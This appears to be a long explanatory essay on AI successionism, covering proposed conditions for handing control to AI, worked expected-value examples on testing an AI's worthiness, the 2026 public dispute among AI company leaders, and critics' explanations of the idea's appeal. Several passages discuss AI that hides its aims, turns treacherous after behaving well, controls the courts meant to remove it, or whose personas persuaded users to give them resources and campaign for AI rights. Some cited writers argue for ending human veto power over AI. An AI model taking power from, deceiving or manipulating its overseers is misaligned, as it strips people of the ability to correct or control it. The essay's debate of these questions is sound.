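Vox says that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming very influential, and Samuel later discussed its growth on The Gray Area, a Vox podcast. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier agrees that it is influential but thinks few people hold it. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that the few who believe humans should get out of the way of AI hold "stations of great influence". Neither he nor Samuel offers a count. Lanier's description is more cautious and fits the New York meeting at least as well, since an invitation-only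 meeting can gather most of the believers in a city and still be small.

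## When a handover would be justified, and who could judge

In WIRED's report on his San Francisco symposium, Faggella said that his group, if anything, favors slowing AI progress to make sure it is going in the right direction. As the title of his essay *Our Final Imperatives* suggests, he thinks choosing a successor is among the last important jobs people will have.

Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix separates the future people want from how they want to get there. Two people who both hope for minds far beyond the human can still disagree completely about policy. Faggella himself hopes for such minds, but he also interviews people about international governance, because no company or country can safely slow down for long if its rivals will not.

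Effective accelerationists want much the same future as Faggella, and they want it as fast as possible. Since they have no special loyalty to biological life, they are at least as willing as he is to see machines take over from people. They mostly trust open competition to sort good systems from bad ones, and they fear a government or company with sole control of AI more than they fear AI itself. They also point out that delay harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI could have designed. These are reasonable arguments for building useful AI quickly, but designing drugs does not require building a successor to humanity.

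One person who has followed the arguments of Guillaume Verdon, the movement's founder, thinks Verdon expects advanced AI to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience. If so, Verdon and Faggella agree on much of what would be good but disagree about whether it will come about without anyone aiming for it. Competition gives little reason to expect that it will, because a bookkeeping AI would not earn more by being sentient and enjoying its work.

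### What anyone would have to check

Slowing down helps only if people can use the time to learn whether a candidate is worthy. Martin Rees would welcome machine successors if they were conscious, and Michael Johnson warned against trusting a machine that cannot suffer, but there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines.

Doctors have made some progress in detecting awareness in patients who cannot speak or move. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. A scanner showed activity in the same part of her brain as in healthy volunteers given the same task, which was good evidence that she was aware. But Owen could interpret the scan only because he could compare it with scans of people who had similar brains and could say what they were experiencing. Researchers have no machine known to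 be conscious that they could use for such a comparison.

An AI's own words are weak evidence of whether it feels anything, since a system trained on human text can describe grief even if it has never felt any. Its developer can also train it to say that it has feelings or that it has none, and either answer then mainly reflects what the developer rewarded.

Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, gives the most detailed list of conditions for a handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote while visiting Forethought. In a footnote, he sides with Faggella's "worthy successor" against the "eternal hominid kingdom". He wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They should be good at moral philosophy and willing to change their values, but stable enough to do so only for good reasons. They should be vastly more intelligent than people before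 they make most decisions, and should already have done well where less was at stake, for example in running a company. He does not list consciousness as a condition.

An AI could meet all these conditions and feel nothing. That is less of a problem for Bentham's Bulldog than for Faggella, because Bentham's Bulldog is choosing a decision-maker, and the happy lives he hopes for could belong to other digital minds. But someone, presumably the AI in charge, would have to know whether those minds were conscious before filling galaxies with them, so its makers would need to trust its judgment about consciousness as well as its motives.

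His conditions are also hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Yet he expects a good candidate to hold some moral views that people don't. The philosophers might reject the best AI because they consider those views mistakes, or pass a merely persuasive one because they give credit for any brilliant argument. Running a company is a more practical test, but an AI might behave well there only because customers can leave and employees can sue, so good behavior would not rule out a treacherous turn later.

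Bentham's Bulldog is confident that in 500 years people will "either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". If a superintelligent AI could easily kill everyone and has not done so for centuries, that is decent evidence of goodwill. But people can get this evidence only by taking the risk first, and it would not show whether the AI is conscious, because a friendly machine without feelings would also leave people alive.

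A mistaken handover would matter less if people could reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks irreversibility is a concern with human control too, because humans have also locked in bad institutions for very long periods. He asks why it should be less risky for humans to hold power and perhaps pass it to AI later than for AI to hold it and perhaps pass it back. One answer is that people who keep control can hand it over later if they want to, whereas people who have given it up can recover it only if a much stronger mind agrees.

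Ideally, he would make an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he also writes that a handover would eventually mean giving AIs control of the legal system. An honest AI would still follow the process and step down, but the safeguard is meant for dishonest AIs, and a dishonest AI would control the courts that were supposed to remove it.

### An example with numbers

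Suppose that a world run by a worthy successor is worth 100, a world run by an unworthy one is worth 0, and a world that humans go on running is worth 10. These numbers are invented. An AI exists that has a 30% chance of being worthy. Handing over now is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30.

That is three times as much as never handing over. Someone who accepted the numbers and had only these two choices should therefore hand the world to a machine that is probably unworthy.

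Now suppose that researchers could develop a perfect test. People would hand over to the AI if it passed and keep control if it failed, which is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37.

The extra 7 comes entirely from the cases in which the AI fails and humans keep their 10. If there is a chance *r* of losing everything during the wait, waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × 37, which exceeds 30 if *r* is below 7/37, or about 19%. The test could last about 21 years before the danger canceled the benefit if the risk were 1% a year, or about four years if it were 5%.

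The answer depends heavily on how likely the AI is to be worthy. If the chance is 90%, handing over now is worth 90 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 91, so waiting is a mistake if it carries a risk of just over 1%. An accelerationist who is sure that greater intelligence brings greater value can therefore want to hurry and still care about the outcome. Faggella and the accelerationist disagree about whether anyone can justifiably be that confident.

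Real tests make mistakes. Let *s* be the share of worthy AIs that pass and *f* the share of unworthy ones that pass. Before counting any danger from the delay, waiting for the test and following its result is worth

0.3 × [100*s* + 10(1 − *s*)] + 0.7 × 10(1 − *f*).

| Test | Worthy AIs that pass | Unworthy AIs that pass | Value of waiting | Highest risk worth taking to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
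| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 37 | 19% |
| Good | 90% | 20% | 32.9 | 9% |
| Mediocre | 80% | 30% | 29.5 | None |
| Easily fooled | 100% | 90% | 30.7 | 2% |

The mediocre test is worse than no test, although it is right much more often than it is wrong. An AI that failed it would still have about an 11% chance of being worthy. Handing over to that AI would be worth about 11, slightly more than the 10 of a human-led world, so people should hand over whatever the result, and they would gain nothing by waiting for it. A test by conversation would fall roughly in the last row, because almost any fluent system could pass it.

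These results assume that the worst outcome is worth zero. If an unworthy successor might fill the universe with suffering, a more suitable value would be −100, and handing over now would be worth −40. Waiting would still be worth 37 with a perfect test, since it would never let an unworthy AI through. With the good test, waiting would be worth 18.9, which is still better than keeping control forever. With the mediocre test, it would be worth only 8.5, so people with no better test should not hand over at all.

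The example also treats the chance that the AI is worthy as fixed, which probably understates the case for waiting. People can use the time to build a better AI as well as to examine the one they have. If research raised the chance from 30% to 60%, handing over without any test would be worth 60, and waiting would be worthwhile even if it carried a risk of almost 50%.

### If humanity were nearly lost anyway

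Nina Panickssery would reject the numbers, because she does not want her own kind replaced, even by something better. She might value a worthy successor's world at 5, half as much as the human one. In that case, no test could justify a handover while people had a reasonable future of their own.

She concedes that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. If a successor has a value of 5 and a 30% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of 1.5. A human future with a value of 10 has a lower expected value only if its chance of coming about is below 15%. On these numbers, extinction would have to be more than 85% likely before she should agree to the attempt, and she thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low.

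Her concession applies much better to an approaching asteroid than to an AI company. If the main danger to humanity comes from building superintelligence, the people building it can reduce the danger by stopping, and they should not count a risk they are creating as a reason to prepare humanity's heir. An employee might reply that rivals would carry on anyway, and the one who spoke to Teslo did say that nobody could stop superintelligence at this point. The concession would then apply to him only if rivals really would carry on and the result would almost certainly be extinction.

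### The case for trusting AIs that reflect

Bentham's Bulldog wants a handover even if humanity is in no danger. He argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for compassion and honesty whereas evolution did not. He also expects them to be far more intelligent. They would be faster as well, which matters if a new technology creates a threat that no committee could respond to in time.

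He expects little from human decision-making. He guesses that the future people would drift into has less than a tenth of the value of one that AIs arranged as a compromise among reasonable moral views, and that the compromise has less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. A human-led world would then be worth less than 1 on the example's scale, not 10. At a value of 1, a perfect test adds only 0.7, and a 3% risk of losing everything would outweigh that gain. His strict conditions make more sense if people use the wait to improve the AIs, because even a small rise in the AIs' chance of being worthy would be worth more than the whole human-led future.

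The guess is so low because he thinks a single moral mistake could waste almost all of the future's potential value. According to *totalism*, the best population is the one with the most total well-being, even if each life in it is barely worth living. On a *critical-level* view, adding a happy life makes the world better only if that life is happier than some threshold. If creating vast numbers of lives below the threshold were the best way to increase the total, the totalist's ideal world would be worse than an empty one by critical-level standards. By totalist standards, the critical-level ideal might have only about 1% of the value possible.

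If there are objective moral facts, he wants AIs to find the right answer and act on it. If there are none, he would have them act like a parliament. Suppose that after ideal reflection half of humanity would be totalists, 30% would think that mainly the interests of particular people count, and 20% would accept a critical level. The AI would then give each view seats in proportion to its support. This is a sensible way to share decisions among people who disagree, but it also shows why his estimates are shaky. If the best worlds according to two reasonable theories are so different, a compromise might be mediocre by both.

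He compares a human veto over wise AIs to giving a chess beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. The beginner would only make the moves worse, because everyone knows that Carlsen is stronger and that he is trying to win. But if Carlsen's friends had bet heavily against him, a beginner who could only stop him from giving away his queen would still be useful. A human veto mainly protects against an AI with different aims, and there is no equivalent of tournament results to show what an AI's aims are.

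Bentham's Bulldog admits that after a handover most humans would no longer make the important decisions. He thinks this matters much less than the interests of future digital minds, who might vastly outnumber people and whom people might neglect as badly as they neglect farm animals. One of his routes to a handover is to give those minds the vote, after which they would win every election. He regards this as an extension of liberal democracy, but that description would fit poorly if a company could create enough digital minds to form a majority.

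Like Bostrom, he offers skeptics a compromise in which humans would have free use of the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the cosmos. But he acknowledges that if the AIs concluded that the best use of space was an immense population of barely worthwhile lives, most people might be horrified to have agreed to this.

Leaving the solar system to humans and the galaxies to an AI would protect people against some mistakes about the AI but not others. If the AI kept its promises but felt nothing, the value of the galaxies would be lost, but humans would still have the solar system and lives worth living. If it had lied about its intentions, it could take the solar system at any time. Anyone who accepts the bargain therefore still needs to know that the AI is honest, though knowing whether it is conscious becomes less urgent.

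### Thinking first

Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction and then take as long as it needed to decide what future to aim for. Until it had decided, it would avoid steps it could not undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends ways to keep options open, including delaying decisions about who governs space, slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities, and making any new system of world government explicitly temporary.

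For someone who wants the greatest possible amount of happiness, delaying a handover would sacrifice little. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the universe will last so much longer than that. People alive now would lose more from a delay, since they would miss whatever a good successor might have done for them, but a bad successor would kill them.

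The practical difficulty is making everyone wait. An authority strong enough to prevent every company and army from building a superintelligence might also be strong enough to rule forever, which is why Forethought lists preventing autocracy among the ways to keep options open. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, is wary of some efforts to keep AI out of government decisions because they make it less likely that a handover ever happens.

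He also doubts that people would act on what they learned. For example, he expects them to ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. This is a fair point about human weakness, but it also creates a problem for his plan, because people would have to follow the advice to give AIs power before the AIs could act on their better judgment.

People might also lose the ability to judge a handover while they were still deciding on it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand the systems that control the world, such as finance, politics and science. People in that position who undertook a long reflection would depend on AIs to explain the choice they were making.

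### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Few mentioned a successor in Faggella's sense. They mostly discussed a world in which humans survive and AI makes the important choices for them, so the dispute was about control and hardly addressed whose experiences make the future worth having.

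Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already given a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry largely accept that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", he said, and he did not accuse them all of wanting it. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as a statement of his own views.

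In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The employees' reasoning starts from cases like self-driving cars. If machines demonstrably save more lives than human drivers do, refusing to let them drive seems irrational, and the same might one day be true of preventing disasters.

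Mills contrasted this with statements by two rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to Castro, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. A company spokesperson had already told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

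Amodei's defense depends on distinguishing governing from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, too, called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but was "mixed" on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought society might need to limit how freely AI builds the next AI, and to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs.

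The remarks that Mills collected mostly fit this distinction. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI when lives or safety depended on them, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary if enemies of democracy used them first. He had also imagined AIs leading research projects and giving orders to the humans on them. These are large transfers of authority, but none of them makes AI the government, and he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to describing AI government. It presents, as one possibility, an economy in which AIs hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and says the AIs' judgments could derive from human values.

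The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address these earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, still found the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He thought the Axios framing was uncharitable at best, because everyone who uses an AI to write code already lets it make some decisions. Williams does not believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have made more explicit statements. Those statements are evidence about the company, but only weak evidence of Amodei's private views.

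His distinction is clear for a single decision but much less clear for thousands. An AI that decided who got a loan, a hospital bed and early release from prison would be doing three tasks, and an elected parliament could still meet every week, but the AI would have more influence over many people's lives than the parliament did. A country could reach this point without voting on a handover, and each step might look as sensible as letting a safer machine drive.

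Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", in which they repeat phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Their statements and his are hard to tell apart. They all say that people should stay in charge while selling systems that do more and more without people. How much of its own research each company lets AI direct would be a better guide to its intentions. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wants governments to receive reports on how much of the work of building AI the companies have automated.

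Anthropic's written principles for Claude show that a company can have ambitious hopes for an AI's values and still be cautious about giving it power. In a passage quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, the company hopes that if there is a "true, universal ethics", Claude will be good by its standards and not just by those of one culture. Ginevra Davis's proposal of cosmic alignment expressed a similar hope. But an AI can care about the true ethics and still accept correction from people, just as a judge can have firm moral views and still leave office when her term ends.

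Mowshowitz thinks that most company leaders know a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but have nothing better. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI and ensuring that trustworthy systems always stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. Even that would require a limit on how fast the technology advances, and Mowshowitz writes that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

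## Critics' explanations of why the idea attracts AI builders

The heads of AI companies deny wanting a handover, but some of their employees have told journalists that they would accept one, or even that they would not mind if no humans survived. Several critics have tried to explain why people come to hold such views, though these explanations don't settle whether successionism is true. An inventor may believe that his medicine works because he has put his savings into it, and it may work anyway. Someone who knows about the savings has reason to check his evidence more carefully, but still has to check it before deciding whether the medicine works.

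### A story in which the builder is a hero

The most detailed explanation comes from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he asks why successionist claims would spread, setting aside whether they are true.

He starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Errors can also arise when two of a person's own beliefs conflict. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort *cognitive dissonance*, and people try to get rid of it. Someone who builds AI, thinks it may kill everyone and wants to see himself as a good man experiences severe dissonance.

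Kulveit lists four other sources of discomfort. People grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, they dread extinction, and they want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from a few centuries of progress that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with warnings about AI. He expects the pressure to grow as AGI approaches and to be strongest among people who work on it or know those who do.

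He then argues that culture can produce a comforting idea without anyone designing it. People constantly repeat, combine and alter ideas, and most of the variants disappear. A variant that relieves a discomfort many people share tends to catch on, whether or not it is true. For AI builders, the ideal story would make them heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. A story in which they light a flame of consciousness that will burn for billions of years does all three.

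Kulveit says the ingredients for such stories are already in circulation. Some belittle humanity, as when Faggella tweeted, "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Others present AIs as humanity's children, or their arrival as inevitable. Others celebrate power, and Kulveit's example is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, which paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto. But the passage Kulveit quotes praises people as the masters of technology, which fits poorly with the idea that they should give way to it.

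Kulveit's account does not fit Faggella very well. Faggella runs a market research firm and does not build AI, and he favors slowing down, which would be surprising if the belief existed to excuse haste. The idea also appeared in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988, when few AI researchers had much reason to feel guilty. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not who thought of it first.

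A more serious problem with Kulveit's theory is that builders have easier ways to feel better. He mentions some of them, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" and "the risk is not that high", and calls successionism a less common outcome. His theory therefore explains why builders want a comforting story, but not why some choose one that would horrify the people around them. The laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo thought superintelligence was unstoppable, but he had found no heroic role for himself and was still afraid that everyone would die.

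One reader doubted that most successionists ever feel the fear or sadness that Kulveit says the idea relieves. The reader thought they believe so firmly in progress that they never seriously consider the downsides.

### Evidence that would test it

Kulveit predicts, without offering data, that the pressure toward such beliefs is greatest near the people building AGI. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a larger share inside the companies. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence, because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, and supporting a handover is different from welcoming replacement. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Nina Panickssery says that a large fraction of the safety community endorses replacement if the AI is good enough. If she is right, guilt about building AI may matter less than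 Kulveit thinks, because many of these people have spent their careers trying to make it safer.

Even a reliable survey showing that successionists are more common inside the companies than outside would not establish the cause, since people who look forward to machine successors are more likely to apply for jobs building them. Researchers could survey the same people before they joined a company and again a few years later. If most successionists already held the view when they applied, they did not acquire it through the job.

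Builders who became successionists at work might have been relieving guilt or just listening to colleagues' arguments. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare builders who think AI is likely to end humanity with builders who do not, because only the first group has that guilt to relieve. If, hypothetically, 20% of the first group and 8% of the second were successionists, the gap of 12 percentage points might only mean that anyone who expects extinction tries to make peace with it. The researchers should therefore ask biologists the same questions. If the gap among biologists were also 12 points, building AI would make no difference to it. If it were 2 points, the extra 10 among builders would be what Kulveit would predict. The survey should ask how likely AI is to end humanity, not how dangerous it is, because someone who has come to welcome replacement may no longer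 call it a danger.

A 1959 experiment suggests another test. The psychologist Leon Festinger and a colleague had students do an hour of dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks more highly, presumably because they had no good excuse for lying and so came to believe what they had said. By this reasoning, an engineer who earns $5 million a year needs a heroic story less than a graduate student who does similar work for a small stipend. However, there is some doubt about the theory behind this reasoning. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which students write an essay against their own views. Those who felt free to refuse did not change their minds more than those who had little choice, although the theory predicts that they should.

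People who have given up the belief could also help. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that he used to hold it. He thinks the physicist Max Tegmark put the idea best in *Life 3.0*, which contrasts organisms shaped almost entirely by evolution, humans who can learn, and machines that could redesign their own software and hardware. Shapiro still finds the arguments compelling and expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters, but he no longer thinks this makes replacement right, or even likely. He seems to have been persuaded by one set of arguments and then by another. But people are poor judges of their own motives, so it would be more useful to collect many such histories and see whether people tend to drop the belief after leaving the industry.

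### What chatbots may add

Kulveit thinks that AI systems may spread milder versions of the idea. A chatbot can take on a persona, a character with a name and opinions, and users can copy the text that produced it into new conversations. Users who believe that a persona is conscious and cares about them have a reason to preserve and share it. The personas that spread may therefore be the ones that claim to be conscious, even if nobody intends this. Kulveit mentions the "spiral" personas, many of which talk about a union of humans and AI and have grand theories of history.

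Companies work against this because they want assistants that seem harmless and content to serve, and they often instruct the assistants to deny being conscious. Kulveit therefore expects chatbots to talk about "partnership", "cosmic evolution" and moral rights for AIs but rarely call openly for replacement, though he says the overall effect is unclear. Many people who want a partnership with AI, or rights for it, would oppose a handover, so a chatbot that spread these ideas might not create successionists. A randomized trial could test this by giving some users an assistant that talks this way and others one that does not, then asking both groups a few months later who should run the future.

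### Kulveit's answers to the idea itself

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and an appendix to his essay lists nine arguments against it. In two of them, he argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand anything over. One reader objected that this concedes too much, because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle even if humans had reached the limit of their intelligence. Another thought waiting was unrealistic because AI improves so much faster than people or their institutions.

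His best argument is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if this supported the successions that are likely to happen if nobody prevents them. This is a strong objection to using the idea of a worthy successor to justify racing ahead. It is weaker against Faggella, who says that a successor might be unworthy.

Kulveit also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for wisdom. He points to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Few people would want that model to run the future, but some of its personas persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for subscribers within days. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, so people could become more convinced that an AI deserves power even if it is no wiser.

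He also argues that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history was heading. This is a good reason for suspicion, but opponents of slavery made similar claims and were right about slavery. He adds that people do not yet understand consciousness or value, that much of what is good about humans may be too subtle to put into an argument, and that replacing humanity might permanently destroy these things.

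The last two arguments are about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. Derek Shiller's proposal for a gradual and voluntary end to humanity avoids this objection, but it would need far more volunteers than anyone has found. Kulveit also denies that people alive today have the right to decide this for all future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get them here. The appeal to ancestors is weaker, because many of them would have been appalled by religious freedom, and few people today count that against it.

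### Religion in secular form

Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that successionism is religion in secular form, with a history running from the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. She attributes its appeal to hope, so her explanation can apply to people who don't build AI and have nothing to feel guilty about.

In a speech Pico wrote in 1486, God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine. Four centuries later, Nikolai Fyodorov, the Moscow librarian who inspired Russian cosmism, looked to science to fulfill this ambition, hoping it would end death and bring back everyone who had ever died. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution was drawing all minds together toward an "Omega Point", where they would unite with God. The biologist Julian Huxley, who did not believe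 in a personal God, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book and popularized the word "transhumanism". Kurzweil, who has answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists, expects people to merge with machines.

Some of these connections are documented. Huxley knew Teilhard, and Faggella calls his own view a kind of cosmism. Others may be only resemblances. Fyodorov's views fit successionism poorly, since he wanted each generation to devote itself to resurrecting its parents, not to make way for something better.

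An essay by Ginevra Davis, who spoke at the San Francisco symposium, is better evidence that the idea can work like a religion. Teslo quotes the essay, *The Silicon Man*, in which Davis writes that "humans exist as an intermediary step" and that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo thinks that in such writing humanity's extinction has become something like a cosmic vocation. A vocation relieves guilt and also gives people a purpose and a place in a very large story. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a related dream in which technology will repair a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from matter, which is much what Christians have promised God will do.

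None of this makes successionism false. Samuel's humanism also descends partly from Pico, and many historians trace the modern belief in human equality partly to Christianity, yet atheists can hold that belief for good reasons. The religious history is more useful as a warning about conduct, because people who believe they are bringing about salvation have often been willing to impose sacrifices on others who never asked to be saved.

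### Money and office

Samuel also claims that successionism is linked to political power. At Faggella's New York symposium, the only such link was the presence of unnamed guests from policy think tanks. Brad Carson, the only named speaker who had held political office, opposed the idea.

The press reports do not name the technologists with the most obvious political power as attendees of either symposium. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections and then led a campaign to cut the federal government. Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance's run for the Senate, two years before Vance became vice president.

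Their views are also less clear than their influence. Thiel has said that the human race should survive, and Torres finds no sign that he wants separate AIs to replace it. Musk spent years opposing Larry Page's enthusiasm for digital successors. But Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post from October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement. The comparison implies that humans lose control, but not that they go extinct, since a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its work.

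### The cheerful apocalyptics

David A. Price, who wrote about these views in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, had thought AI researchers were either optimists about alignment or "doomers" who wanted a pause. Then he met a third kind, who seemed to be asking "what's the big deal, anyway?" In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes Faggella, who told Price for the essay that the eternal seat of all moral value would not be "opposable thumbs".

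Price called these people the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and, according to excerpts on Slashdot, found two value judgments in their thinking. One is a distaste for the human body, which they see as slow, fragile and outdated. The other is a version of "might makes right". The second fits Page, who reportedly wanted people to stop restraining digital minds so that the best minds could win. It is less fair to Richard Sutton, who told Price that losing humanity would be acceptable if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Sutton's condition concerns value, not strength. Faggella's standard is meant to exclude a successor that is merely strong.

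Shapiro thinks Faggella's worldview is rooted in misanthropy, because it requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and beyond redemption. Faggella's tweet about apes gives this reading some support. But his argument requires only that something better than humanity is possible. People can believe that without despising humanity, just as a woman can hope her grandchildren will be wiser than she is without despising herself.

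Landymore finds it inconsistent to treat humanity as expendable while giving it an important role in the cosmos as a stepping stone. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because humanity could be essential until it builds its successor and expendable afterward. But the objection suggests why the view might appeal to AI builders in particular. If humanity's purpose is to create its successor, the people who create it have the most important job in history.

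### Torres and the two kinds of extinction

Émile Torres calls all of these views *pro-extinctionism*. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving successors. Torres accuses many technologists of winning public support by saying they oppose human extinction when they oppose only the final kind.

This distinction is useful to anyone listening to a speech about saving humanity, but it is hardly a criticism of Faggella, who says openly that he expects people to fade out. Truthdig also complains that many AI enthusiasts would accept an involuntary end to humanity, whereas the philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to end mostly insist that the end be voluntary. Shiller would not accept an involuntary end, but Sutton's advice not to resist succession leaves people little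 room to refuse.

In October 2026 Torres criticized journalists, including Samuel, for using the narrower label "AI successionism". Torres distinguishes a "replacement view" from a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans would live on beside posthumans, but considers coexistence totally implausible.

The wider label groups together people who disagree about what to do. Torres includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about one another. Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known campaigners for a ban on building superintelligence. The label describes what he and Page might each accept in an extreme case, but it is a poor guide to which policies either would support. Critics have made a similar complaint about "TESCREAL", an acronym Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined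 for seven overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism, cosmism and longtermism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all.

### The same method turned around

The fear of AI is just as easy to explain away, so if such explanations were enough to refute a belief, they would refute both sides. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of the fear's appeal is the feeling of knowing an enormously important secret. One person who thinks AI very likely to end in disaster wondered whether this was the comfortable belief, because further bad news hardly hurts and no personal failure makes much difference. People can also compare the fear to religion, since it too has prophets and an approaching end of the world.

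Each side describes the other's views as an infection. Kulveit writes about how to avoid becoming a "host" for successionist ideas and how to build "antibodies" to them. Jaron Lanier told Price that some AI researchers think people who favor humans have caught a "reprehensible mind virus", and that these researchers blame parenthood for making people too committed to their species.

Kulveit accepts that people hold some beliefs because they are useful, not because they relieve discomfort, such as the belief that they should stop at red lights. He thinks successionism is different because it does not help anyone predict or do anything, and because ethics is so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any conclusion. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse its popular forms. This is a fair reason to suspect motives more than usual, but the difficulty of ethics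 affects his own conclusions too, and suspicion about motives does not show whether Shiller's argument works.

Richard Ngo, a guest in Faggella's Worthy Successor series, made a related criticism of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He agreed that the forces Kulveit describes are powerful, but thought it bad form to analyze opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three essays: a neutral one on how sets of ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and only then one on why it spreads. He also thought someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and that Kulveit's side had in effect developed a new weapon. Kulveit replied that he had notes on the spread of "doom" ideas too, and that readers tend to get lost without a concrete case, but he accepted that he could have used several.

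Another reader soon gave an example of what worried Ngo, spending about an hour turning Kulveit's nine arguments into slogans such as "Satan was a flatterer too". The reader then felt bad about "essentially manufacturing ammunition". Someone else replied that humanity has to win to survive, and that winning takes ammunition. Slogans reach people who will never read a long essay, but "AI replacement is literally fascism", another from the same reader, would not help anyone tell a conscious and kindly successor from a paperclip maximizer, which voters may one day need to do.

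### In defense of asking

One defender of the Worthy Successor series reads it as asking what kind of process should shape the future, without presuming that AIs must take over, and thinks critics' objections to it are misdirected. The defender shares their dislike of an ideology that treats human life as just a number, but points out that people in a democracy already give up some power and gain other kinds of freedom in return. The defender therefore finds it reasonable to ask which powers humans should keep, which they should share, and with whom.

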